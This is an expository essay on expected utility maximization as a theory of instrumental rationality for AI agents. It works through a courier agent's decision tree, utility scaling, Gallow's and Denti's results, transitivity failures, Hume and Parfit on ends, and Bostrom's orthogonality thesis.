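# Expected utility maximization as an account of instrumental rationality in AI agents

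## Decision trees, lotteries and the rule of maximizing expected utility

Expected utility maximization is a rule for choosing when results are uncertain. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a *utility*, to every possible result, with higher numbers for better results. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Philosophers and economists often treat the rule as an account of *instrumental rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four major challenges to it. AI textbooks adopt the rule too. *Artificial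 Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Expected Utility of a Policy*, states that a rational agent ought to adopt the plan with the highest expected utility.

The rule of maximizing expected utility grew out of the study of gambling. In their letters of 1654, Pascal and Fermat judged games of chance by the money a player could expect to win. Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory* that Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer later replaced money with utility, partly because a fixed sum is worth less to someone who already has plenty. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few formal conditions, its choices maximize expected utility for some assignment of utilities.

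Much formal work on AI agents takes the rule of maximizing expected utility for granted. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts the rule too, but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". On his account, it concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are. Assessing that claim requires an exact statement of the rule, which depends on the concepts of decision trees, strategies and lotteries.

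### A courier's decision tree

Take a software agent in charge of a delivery van. Its evening can end in three ways. The parcel arrives today (A), it arrives tomorrow (B), or it goes missing (C). The agent ranks A above B and B above C. It can keep the van at the depot overnight, or it can send the van out at once and risk finding that a flood has blocked the road. The possibilities look like this:

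- **Wait**: B for certain
- **Go**
  - road open (probability 0.7): A
  - road blocked (probability 0.3), and the agent chooses again
    - **Return**: B with probability 0.9, C with probability 0.1
    - **Shortcut**: A with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.6

This is a *decision tree*, a diagram of choices and chance events in sequence. At a *choice node*, the agent picks the next branch. The courier has two choice nodes, one at the depot and one at the flood. At a *chance node*, the world determines the next branch, and each branch has a set probability. Every path ends at a *final outcome*. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2*, draw a similar tree for a delivery robot that can wear protective pads or not and can take a short way past some stairs or a longer, safer one. An accident is possible on either route, so the robot faces eight outcomes, from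 "quick, no weight" to severe damage.

The courier's tree has six end points but only three outcomes, because several paths can lead to the same outcome. Delivery tomorrow after a quiet night at the depot and delivery tomorrow after a failed trip both count as B. Grouping them this way is right only if the courier's goals concern only whether and when the parcel arrives. If wasted fuel also mattered to it, B would have to be split into two outcomes.

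The probabilities in the tree are fixed in advance, both in Tarsney's set-up and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Thoma points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem holds whether the probabilities are read as objective chances or as an agent's own degrees of belief. The second reading is the natural one for a van in the field, because 0.7 is the courier's estimate, perhaps from rainfall and traffic data, and may be a bad one. An agent can follow the rule perfectly and still do badly because its probabilities are poor.

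### Strategies and the lotteries they produce

A *strategy* specifies what the agent does at every choice node, including those it may never reach. AI researchers usually call this a *policy*, and the textbook section *Sequential Decisions*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the same idea of a specification for all contingencies. A *pure* strategy names one action at each node. With two actions at each of two nodes, the courier has four pure strategies, but the two that begin with Wait differ only in what the van would do at a flood it never encounters. They can be treated as one, which leaves three strategies to compare: Wait, Go-Return and Go-Shortcut.

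Each strategy, run through the tree, yields a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. Tarsney writes L(t, s) for the lottery that strategy s produces in tree t. To find it, one multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in the same outcome. Writing the probabilities in the order A, B, C:

- Wait gives (0, 1, 0).
- Go-Return gives A whenever the road is open, so 0.7. It gives B when the road is blocked and the van gets home safely, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and C when the return trip goes wrong, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The lottery is (0.70, 0.27, 0.03).
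- Go-Shortcut reaches A by two paths, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and loses the parcel with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The lottery is (0.82, 0, 0.18).

A *mixed* strategy assigns probabilities to the actions at one or more nodes. If the courier sets out and then flips a fair coin to choose between Return and Shortcut, its lottery is the midpoint of the lotteries those two choices would give, (0.76, 0.135, 0.105). By varying the odds at the two nodes, it can reach any weighted average of the three lotteries. Plotted on a plane, the three lotteries are the corners of a triangle, and their weighted averages fill it.

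Reducing a strategy to a lottery discards information about the route to each outcome. An agent that chooses by lotteries alone therefore treats two strategies that produce the same lottery as interchangeable, however different their routes. If the agent cares about some feature of a route, the description of the outcomes has to include that feature for it to affect the choice.

### The rule

The courier can't choose an action from the ranking A over B over C alone. Go-Shortcut has the highest chance of both delivering the parcel today and losing it, so the courier also needs to know how much better A is than B compared with how much better B is than C. A *utility function* represents this by assigning a number to each outcome. The order of the numbers shows which outcomes are better, and the sizes of the gaps between them show how much better.

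The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to find such numbers, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. One assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then offers the agent a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble on the other two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Suppose the courier is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Then u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0. The procedure presupposes that the agent evaluates gambles by their expected utility, so it cannot by itself show that the agent does.

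The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Go-Return has an expected utility of 0.70 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.889.

| Strategy | A | B | C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Go-Return | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.889 |
| Go-Shortcut | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

So the courier sends the van out and has it turn back if it meets a flood. Tossing a coin at the flood would have an expected utility of 0.8545, halfway between those of the two strategies it mixes. The expected utility of any mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of pure strategies, so randomizing can tie with the best pure strategy but never beat it.

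The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the outcomes utilities of 5, 3.8 and 1. The strategies then score 3.8, 4.556 and 4.28, in the same order as before. Changing only the middle utility can change that order. Lowering u(B) to 0.4 on the original scale leaves the courier's ranking of A over B over C unchanged, but Go-Return falls to 0.808 and Go-Shortcut, still at 0.82, becomes the best strategy.

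Tarsney's definition of an expected utility maximizer generalizes the example. It starts with a finite set of at least three outcomes and covers every finite decision tree whose paths end in outcomes from that set. An agent is an expected utility maximizer if there is a single utility function u on the outcomes such that, in every such tree, the agent follows a strategy whose lottery has an expected value of u at least as high as that of any other available lottery. The agent may break ties in any way. Since the set of outcomes is finite, the utilities have a maximum and a minimum, and one can rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

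The order of the clauses matters because it requires *one* function u to work for *all* the trees. If an observer could pick a new function for each tree, the courier could value B at 0.7 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, take the shortcut only on Tuesdays with nothing else changed, and still count as maximizing expected utility. A single function rules this out. The minimum of three outcomes matters too, because with two, the rule only requires making the better one as likely as possible, and there is no middle outcome to trade against risk. A function that gives every outcome the same number meets the definition trivially, since it makes all strategies equally good. Tarsney sets this case aside later in the paper because such a system has, in effect, no final goals.

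### Working backward from the last choice

The table compares complete strategies from the standpoint of the depot. Another way to solve the tree is backward induction, which decision analysts also call folding back or rolling back. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, describe the standard procedure. At each of the last choice nodes, the analyst calculates the expected utility of every option, keeps the best one and replaces the node with its value. The analyst then does the same for the choice nodes one step earlier, and continues until none remain.

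The courier's last choice is at the flood. Return is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and Shortcut is worth 0.4, so the courier keeps Return and replaces the node with that value. Back at the depot, Go is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.889, against 0.70 for Wait. The courier therefore chooses Go, then Return, the same result as before and with the same value.

The agreement comes from the way expected utility adds up. Any strategy that starts with Go is worth

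0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × (expected utility of what the courier does at the flood).

The first term doesn't depend on what the agent chooses at the flood, and the weight on the second is positive. A better choice at the flood therefore always improves the whole strategy, so a best strategy never contains a suboptimal continuation that the agent has some chance of reaching. The same argument works at any node of any finite tree.

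It fails for many other rules, including some that sound prudent. Suppose the operators had instead told the courier to make delivery today as likely as possible without ever accepting more than a 20 percent chance of losing the parcel. Comparing complete strategies at the depot, the courier would pick Go-Shortcut, which has an 82 percent chance of delivery today and an 18 percent chance of loss, just within the limit. But if the van meets the flood, the shortcut then carries a 60 percent chance of loss, so a courier that applies the instruction afresh turns back. A courier that worked backward through the tree would therefore choose Go-Return from the outset. The same instruction gives different answers in the same tree depending on when the courier does the calculation.

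Decision analysts have disagreed about what to conclude from such cases. LaValle and Wapman (1986), in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!*, argued that folding back is legitimate only for agents that satisfy *independence*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. A reply, *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, argued that most backward analyses are proper without independence, and that the illegitimate step is turning the tree into a single choice among complete strategies.

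Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, narrowed the disagreement with a simple example. An ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the day is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst could draw the weather first and the crowd second, draw the crowd first and the weather second, or put all four combinations on one chance node, and the vendor's situation would be the same. Sarin and Wakker proved that anyone who treats the three drawings as equivalent, and who also folds back, must satisfy independence. Their proof needs only standard background assumptions, such as a complete and transitive ordering of the options and a preference for more profit over less. They judged the remaining step from independence to full expected utility to be fairly short. An agent that violates independence while keeping those background assumptions must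 therefore give up folding back or let its choices depend on how the tree is drawn.

### A fixed ranking of situations

A node together with everything that can follow it forms a smaller tree, called a *subtree*. An expected utility maximizer values each subtree at the highest expected utility it can get from there on. The courier's position at the flood is worth 0.63, and its position at the depot, with both options open, is worth 0.889. Tarsney points out that the agent therefore chooses at every choice node according to a ranking of subtrees that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the other options, the larger tree, or what the agent has done before.

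Suppose the courier could also use a drone that delivers the parcel today half the time and otherwise drops it in a river. The drone has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the courier doesn't use it. Adding the drone also can't make the courier prefer Wait to Go, because the expected utility of each depends only on its own possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Changing the larger tree can affect whether the courier sets out, but not what the courier does on reaching the flood. Suppose the rains get worse, so that the road is blocked nine times in ten. At the flood, Return still beats Shortcut by 0.63 to 0.40. But Go is now worth only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.667, less than the 0.70 for Wait, so the courier waits.

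Past choices are likewise irrelevant in themselves. An hour already spent on the road is no reason to keep going, and neither is a plan made that morning. Like the wasted fuel, they could matter only as part of an outcome.

Huntley and Troffaes call a solution *subtree perfect* when what it prescribes in each subtree is what the agent would choose if that subtree were the whole problem. In their example, someone turns down scones, planning to choose ice cream when later offered ice cream or cake. If the same person would have chosen cake or had no preference when offered only ice cream or cake, the solution is not subtree perfect. Huntley and Troffaes consider a much wider class of choice rules than expected utility, which need not use probabilities or utilities. They prove that, for these rules, subtree perfectness is equivalent to agreement between planning in advance and choosing locally.

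All this relies on the standard assumption, which Tarsney adopts, that agents are certain their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximizing expected utility at later nodes. Without it, the value of a subtree has to be calculated differently. Suppose the courier knows that, once the van is on the road, an operator will lower its utility for delivery tomorrow from 0.7 to 0.4. It can then predict that if it meets a flood it will take the shortcut (0.4 against 0.36 for turning back), so by its present utilities Go is worth 0.82 instead of 0.889. The classic example is Ulysses, whose choice the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a decision tree. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home, but he foresees that their song will change his preferences and that he will stay. A naïve planner sails unbound because the best outcome is on that branch,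 while a sophisticated planner predicts his later choice and has the crew tie him to the mast.

### Final and instrumental goals

The worth of subtrees makes precise the distinction between final and instrumental goals, which people usually draw loosely. A *final goal* is something the agent values for its own sake, and in this framework the utilities of final outcomes represent it. *Instrumental goals* are the agent's dispositions to choose some subtrees over others. The courier picks the road over the depot because of the lotteries it can reach from the road, not because being on the road is a final goal.

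The same calculation shows how much risk the courier would accept to achieve an instrumental goal. Suppose the van must first cross a weak bridge, where the parcel falls into the water with probability p. Crossing then has an expected utility of (1 − p) × 0.889, which is higher than that of waiting as long as p is below about 0.21. The courier would therefore accept a one-in-five risk of its worst outcome to reach a position it does not value in itself. This threshold depends on the courier's utilities. Tarsney examines how much an observer can predict about such choices without knowing an agent's utilities.

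### Calculating and acting as if

None of this requires the courier to do arithmetic, because Tarsney's definition concerns which strategies an agent follows, not how it arrives at them. One courier might calculate expected utilities from stored utilities and probabilities, while another might follow a two-line table: set out, and turn back if the road is blocked. The two behave identically in the original tree. Thoma accordingly states the requirement of expected utility theory as maximizing expected utility or acting as if one did. An agent that acts as if it maximizes expected utility, whether or not it actually does, is an *as-if maximizer*.

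However, the definition covers every finite tree that ends in A, B or C, and there are infinitely many of them, so the two-line table would soon depart from the rule. When floods become frequent, for example, a courier following the table still sends the van out, while one that calculates expected utility keeps it in. A match between an agent's behaviour and the rule in one familiar setting is therefore weak evidence that the agent fits the definition, and almost no evidence that it calculates.

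Thoma separates expected utility theory as a standard for judging choices from its use as a procedure for making them, and notes that it could be a good standard but a bad procedure. Agents that are poor at estimating their own expected utilities may get closer to the best choice by following a rule of thumb. An engineer could therefore judge a courier by whether its choices maximize expected utility, but still decide not to build one that calculates expected utilities.

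Philosophers also disagree about what utilities are. On what Thoma calls a *realist* reading, a utility is a quantity in the agent, usually the strength of a desire, that exists whether or not the agent acts on it well. On this reading, a courier with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 that stays at the depot has made a mistake about means. *Constructivists* regard the numbers as a convenient summary of preferences that are already coherent. For them, an agent whose preferences do not fit the rule has no utility function to maximize, so the advice to maximize expected utility is advice to have preferences that fit. That makes the theory look more like an account of coherent preferences than of means and ends, and Thoma observes that constructivists often describe it that way.

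In AI systems, the difference between the two readings can be easy to see. A planning program may store a table of utilities, where anyone can look up the value it gives to a late parcel. If nobody wrote such a table for a system, an observer who assigns utilities to it is, at least at first, summarizing its choices.

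## Why the rule fits any ranking of final outcomes

Tarsney holds that expected utility maximization does not restrict an agent's goals, because it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. A courier that most wants the parcel delivered and a courier that most wants it lost can both follow the rule perfectly. A ranking here orders outcomes from better to worse, with ties allowed, and meets two conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The compatibility claim has a short proof when the number of outcomes is finite, as in Tarsney's definition.

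### Turning a ranking into utilities

We can score each outcome by the number of outcomes the agent ranks strictly below it. The original courier ranks A (delivery today) over B (delivery tomorrow) over C (loss), so A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0.

Such scores always reproduce the ranking. If the agent ranks X strictly above Y, then by transitivity everything below Y is also below X. Y is also below X but not below itself, so X's score is higher by at least one. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, the same outcomes lie below both, so their scores are equal. Completeness guarantees that every pair of outcomes falls under one of these two cases.

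Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use a slightly different construction. They assign a utility of 1 to the worst outcomes, 2 to the worst of those remaining, and so on until every outcome has a number. In one of their examples, a cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, and a viewer wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, as far left as possible. If rows are numbered from the screen and columns from the left, the seat in row r and column c gets a utility of 50r − c + 1, which ranges from 1 for the front right corner to 2,000 for the back left.

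Once the outcomes have numbers, the agent can apply the rule. The arithmetic is the same whichever outcome has the highest number. The table shows the calculation for three rankings of the courier's outcomes, using the scores just described.

| Ranking | Scores of A, B, C | Wait | Go-Return | Go-Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| C over B over A | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
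| A and B tied, both over C | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The second row reverses the original ranking, so this courier most wants the parcel lost. Yet it stays at the depot, because sending the van out would usually lead to same-day delivery, now its worst outcome, and even the shortcut loses the parcel only 18 percent of the time. If late delivery were nearly as bad for it as same-day delivery, with utilities of 0 for same-day delivery, 0.1 for late delivery and 1 for loss, Go-Shortcut would have the highest expected utility, at 0.18, compared with 0.1 for Wait and 0.057 for Go-Return. With either set of utilities, the courier maximizes expected utility just as the original one does.

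The courier in the third row cares only whether the parcel eventually arrives. Osborne and Rubinstein describe preferences of this kind, which divide outcomes into good and bad and favor whatever makes a good outcome most likely. Three outcomes can be ranked in thirteen ways if ties are allowed, and the procedure works for all of them.

The proof shows that an expected utility maximizer could have any ranking, but not that every agent with a ranking maximizes expected utility. The courier whose operators capped the risk of loss at 20 percent could also rank A over B over C, though it followed a different rule.

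### What a ranking leaves open

Scoring by counting spaces the tiers of a ranking in an arbitrary way. Nothing in the ranking A over B over C puts B halfway between the other two. To see how much the spacing matters, set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and let u(B) be any number b between them. The expected utilities are then:

- Wait: b
- Go-Return: 0.70 + 0.27b
- Go-Shortcut: 0.82

Go-Return beats Go-Shortcut when 0.27b is more than 0.12, or when b is above about 0.44. Wait beats Go-Return when 0.73b is more than 0.70, or when b is above about 0.96. So with the same ranking of final outcomes, the best strategy is Go-Shortcut when b is below about 0.44, Go-Return when b is between about 0.44 and 0.96, and Wait when b is higher.

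As in the procedure for measuring utilities, b is the chance of delivery today at which the courier is indifferent between a gamble that otherwise loses the parcel and certain delivery tomorrow. A courier with b = 0.98 would turn down a 95 percent chance of delivery today with a 5 percent chance of loss. A courier with b = 0.3 would accept some gambles that lose the parcel more often than not. Someone who knew only the ranking could not tell which of the three strategies either courier would choose. A ranking leaves more of an agent's behavior undetermined when there are more outcomes. For example, a strict ranking of ten outcomes leaves eight utilities free after one fixes the top and bottom of the scale.

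Whether b is part of the courier's goals may depend on what utilities represent. When Tarsney states the compatibility claim, he says that an agent's ranking of outcomes represents its final goals, but later in the paper he uses the whole utility function to describe those goals. If utilities measure how strongly an agent desires things, b is part of what the courier wants, and the whole utility function is the right description. If they only summarize choices among gambles, b may also reflect how the courier feels about risk, and it is less obvious that an attitude to risk is a final goal. The compatibility claim holds on both readings, because the rule can be applied with any ranking and any value of b.

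### Changes of scale that preserve every choice

Multiplying the courier's utilities by 4 and adding 1 did not change its choices. The same is true of any *positive affine* change, which multiplies every utility by a positive number a and adds a constant k. Since the probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, its expected utility goes from E to aE + k, so the order of any two lotteries stays the same.

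Other changes can keep the ranking of outcomes but alter the ranking of lotteries. For example, cubing the courier's utilities lowers u(B) from 0.7 to 0.343, which makes Go-Shortcut the best strategy.

Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, a set of class notes, gives a short proof that positive affine changes are the only safe ones. Suppose two utility functions, u and v, agree about every pair of lotteries. On the first, B is worth exactly as much as a lottery that gives A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Because the functions agree, B must be worth the same as that lottery on the second function too:

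v(B) = 0.7 × v(A) + 0.3 × v(C).

If v(A) is 5 and v(C) is 1, then v(B) has to be 3.8. The same step works for any outcome between the best and the worst. Each one has a fixed position on the scale, and choosing v(A) and v(C) only sets the length of the scale and where it starts. Writing u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the general formula for an outcome z is

v(z) = [v(A) − v(C)] × u(z) + v(C),

which is a positive affine change of u. An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes needs separate treatment, but in that case both functions are constant and differ only by an added number.

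The result depends on agreement about *every* pair of lotteries. In the courier's own tree, Go-Return is best whether b is 0.5 or 0.9. But if the courier is offered B for certain or a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C, it gambles if b is 0.5 and takes B if b is 0.9. Tarsney's definition leaves so little room to vary the utilities because it covers all finite trees that end in the given outcomes.

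Suppose that whenever one expected utility maximizer ranks an option at least as high as another, a second maximizer does too. Denti proves that the second then either has exactly the same preferences as the first or is indifferent to everything. For example, a second courier can't keep all of the first courier's other preferences while treating delivery today (A) and delivery tomorrow (B) as equally good. The first courier prefers an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C (worth 0.8) to B for certain (worth 0.7). For a courier that values A and B equally, B for certain is worth 1 and the gamble only 0.8, so it prefers B.

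### Utilities that favor either of two acts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which desires would make one act more rational than another, rather than whether a given ranking has utilities to match. Gallow's agent, Sia, is a hypothetical superintelligence with unknown desires. Gallow represents those desires with a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and Sia prefers the act with the higher expected value.

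Proposition 1 in Gallow's paper states that if two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires make the first more rational than the second, and infinitely many make the second more rational than the first. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Because the two acts give different probability distributions, some set of outcomes X is more likely under the first act. Call its probabilities p under the first act and q under the second, so p is greater than q.
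2. Pick any two numbers x and y, with x greater than y. Assign x to every outcome in X and y to every other outcome.
3. The first act is then worth px + (1 − p)y and the second is worth qx + (1 − q)y. The difference is (p − q)(x − y), which is positive.
4. There are infinitely many ways to pick x and y. Swapping the two acts gives the result in the other direction.

For Wait and Go-Return, suppose X contains only B. With a utility of 1 for B and 0 for everything else, Wait scores 1 and Go-Return scores 0.27. If X contains only A instead, Go-Return scores higher, with 0.70 against 0 for Wait.

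For a given X, the proof constructs infinitely many utility functions, but they are all positive affine transformations of each other, so by Denti's result they represent the same preferences on different scales. However, the first act wins by a positive margin, so it still wins after any small enough change to the utility of a single outcome. With three or more outcomes, such changes produce infinitely many different sets of preferences that all favor the first act.

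Gallow's proof also applies to both main schools of decision theory, *causal* and *evidential*. They differ on which probabilities an agent should use to evaluate an act, but under both, the agent should maximize expected utility.

### An option that is never uniquely best

Proposition 1 compares two acts at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that every act on a longer menu is best under some utilities. Suppose the courier can also hand the parcel to another firm. This option, Subcontract, delivers the parcel today with probability 0.40, delivers it tomorrow with probability 0.54, and loses it with probability 0.06.

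Subcontract can beat any one of the other three strategies, depending on the agent's utilities. With the courier's original utilities, it scores 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.778, more than the 0.70 for Wait. It beats Go-Shortcut if b is above about 0.78. For an agent that values only delivery tomorrow, it beats Go-Return by 0.54 to 0.27.

Yet no utility function makes it better than all three at once. The lottery (0.40, 0.54, 0.06) lies strictly inside the triangle whose corners are the lotteries of Wait, Go-Return and Go-Shortcut. The courier could produce the same lottery itself by choosing among the three at random, with probabilities of about 0.479, 0.225 and 0.296. So whatever the utilities are,

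EU(Subcontract) = 0.479 × EU(Wait) + 0.225 × EU(Go-Return) + 0.296 × EU(Go-Shortcut), approximately.

Like a mixed strategy, Subcontract can therefore tie with the best pure strategy but never beat it. A tie requires all three strategies to have the same expected utility, and because the three lotteries form a proper triangle, that happens only when A, B and C have the same utility. So a courier that cares at all about what happens to the parcel always has a better option than Subcontract.

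Gallow makes the same point with a more extreme example. For each possible world, Sia has an act that is certain to bring it about. She also has an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. Unless Sia is indifferent between all the worlds, she does best by choosing an act that is certain to lead to one of her favorites. No desires make the uncertain act better than all the others.

Expected utility maximization is therefore compatible with any ranking of outcomes but not with every choice. If an observer saw the courier hand over the parcel when the other three strategies were open to it, the observer could conclude that the courier was either indifferent among A, B and C or not maximizing expected utility over them. This conclusion would not hold if the outcomes included how the parcel traveled, because the courier might value subcontracting for its own sake.

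### What counts as a ranking

"Any ranking" excludes some patterns of preference that are easy to produce. Suppose three operators each rank the courier's outcomes, and the courier prefers one outcome to another whenever a majority of the operators does:

- The first operator ranks A over B over C.
- The second ranks B over C over A.
- The third ranks C over A over B.

Two of the three operators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utilities fit this pattern, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). Osborne and Rubinstein include this cycle, the Condorcet paradox, among several examples of how a method of forming preferences may fail to produce a ranking. If the courier waited for all the operators to agree, it would avoid the cycle but leave pairs of outcomes unranked.

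People often violate the transitivity condition. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an online questionnaire in which participants compared nine vacation packages two at a time, 36 comparisons in all. Of about 1,300 responses, 85 percent violated transitivity at least once. A quarter of the participants gave intransitive answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Nearly everyone said they were indifferent between those two, but many compared them differently with the third. Such inconsistencies look like mistakes, and Osborne and Rubinstein say that people tend to be embarrassed and change their answers when they learn of them.

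Other challenges to transitivity are more principled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who compares cars by whichever feature stands out, such as speed for one pair, safety for the next and beauty for the last. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why such comparisons have to be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, so anyone who judges one option better than another is committed to it.

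When there are infinitely many outcomes, the counting method can fail, because infinitely many may rank below a given outcome. If the outcomes can be put in a list, we can instead give the first on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and score each outcome by the total weight of those ranked below it. The earlier proof then works unchanged.

But some infinite sets are too large to list, and for these, completeness and transitivity don't guarantee a utility function. Suppose the courier grades every delivery on two continuous scales from 0 to 1, one for the condition of the parcel and one for speed. The courier ranks deliveries by condition and uses speed only to break ties. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

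Osborne and Rubinstein, who credit the result to the economist Gerard Debreu, prove it by contradiction. If a utility function existed, the fastest delivery at each grade of condition would have a higher utility than the slowest, with an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different grades could not overlap, because even the slowest delivery of a parcel in better condition outranks the fastest delivery of one in worse condition. Each interval contains a fraction, so every grade from 0 to 1 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible because, as Georg Cantor proved, there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

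*Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) accordingly treats listable and unlistable sets in separate chapters and adds a denseness condition for the unlistable ones. Roughly, the condition requires that some listable selection of outcomes separate every pair that the agent ranks differently. For AI systems, the failure is mostly of theoretical interest. A computer that stores each grade to a fixed number of digits has only finitely many combinations to rank, so a formula like the one for the 2,000 cinema seats will work.

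### Hume on ends

The compatibility result resembles David Hume's position on reason and the passions. Hume argued that a passion is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person acting on it has chosen "means insufficient for the design'd end". An end that rests on no false belief is therefore beyond rational criticism, however strange it is. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes this passage and distinguishes Hume's own views from Humean instrumentalism, the modern theory that an agent's reasons for acting come from its desires or values.

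The existence of a utility function shows that a ranking has the structure the rule requires. A ranking can have that structure whether or not there is something wrong with it, so the existence of a utility function doesn't establish Hume's position. Someone who believes that reason condemns wanting the parcel lost can accept every step of the proof above. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate, so the theory doesn't answer that question in Hume's favor.

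Derek Parfit's well-known case against Hume's view concerns a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those on Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. He has no false belief about Tuesdays and expects the agony to hurt as much as it would on a Wednesday. Parfit argues that the man's preference is still irrational, while a Humean has to say that it is merely peculiar.

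On a Monday, one can write down utilities for this man by giving no weight to what happens on future Tuesdays. But Parfit adds that when Tuesday comes, the man cares about his pain as much as anyone would. On Monday he prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, but once the agony has begun, he would trade it for mild pain the next day. His ranking of the same outcomes has changed, so no single utility function fits both days, and over the week he doesn't meet Tarsney's definition. This may explain some of the impression that he is irrational. A man who stayed indifferent to his Tuesday pain even while feeling it would avoid this problem, and Parfit's supporters would still have to explain what was wrong with him.

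Kantian philosophers object to Humean instrumentalism on different grounds. According to Hubin, Christine Korsgaard reads Hume as equating a person's end with what they want most, and what they want most with what they actually do. Nobody could then fail to pursue their own ends, and Korsgaard argues that a principle nobody can violate can't guide anyone. Hubin agrees that this would defeat instrumentalism, but attributes the problem to defining wants by behavior, which an instrumentalist can reject. Hubin also doubts that Hume held such a view, because Hume assumes in the passage about insufficient means that people sometimes fail to do what would get them what they want.

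Critics also object that if reasons pass from ends to means, an agent must first have reasons for its ends, and desires alone can't supply them. On this view, the courier that wants the parcel lost may have worked out the best way to lose it, but it has no reason to do so unless losing the parcel is worth doing. Hubin replies that these critics fundamentally misunderstand what instrumentalism is and what it is for. The main question is whether an ultimate end needs its own justification before it can give an agent reasons. Utilities can't answer it, because they describe what an agent prefers without showing whether it has reason to prefer it.

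### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes a related thesis about AI, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. For example, a superintelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

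Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, which doesn't mean it is easy in practice to give a system a chosen goal.

The compatibility result supports the thesis only modestly. It removes one possible objection, because wanting to count sand doesn't by itself violate the rule. But the mathematical existence of a utility function doesn't show that anyone could build a capable system that pursued it, or that such a system would keep the goal as it learned more. Tarsney's definition also describes agents that always choose a best strategy, while Bostrom's thesis covers every level of intelligence, including systems that often choose badly.

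Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis more strongly. Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If so, a system could learn everything there is to know and never acquire a new final goal as a result. Bostrom welcomes this support but argues that the thesis doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

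Bostrom's argument holds even if Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational. The man may still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all that intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires. Bostrom gives a similar answer to *moral realists*, who believe in objective moral facts. Even if any fully rational agent would understand these facts and be motivated by that understanding to act well, an agent could be superb at reasoning about means but lack some other faculty needed to grasp them.

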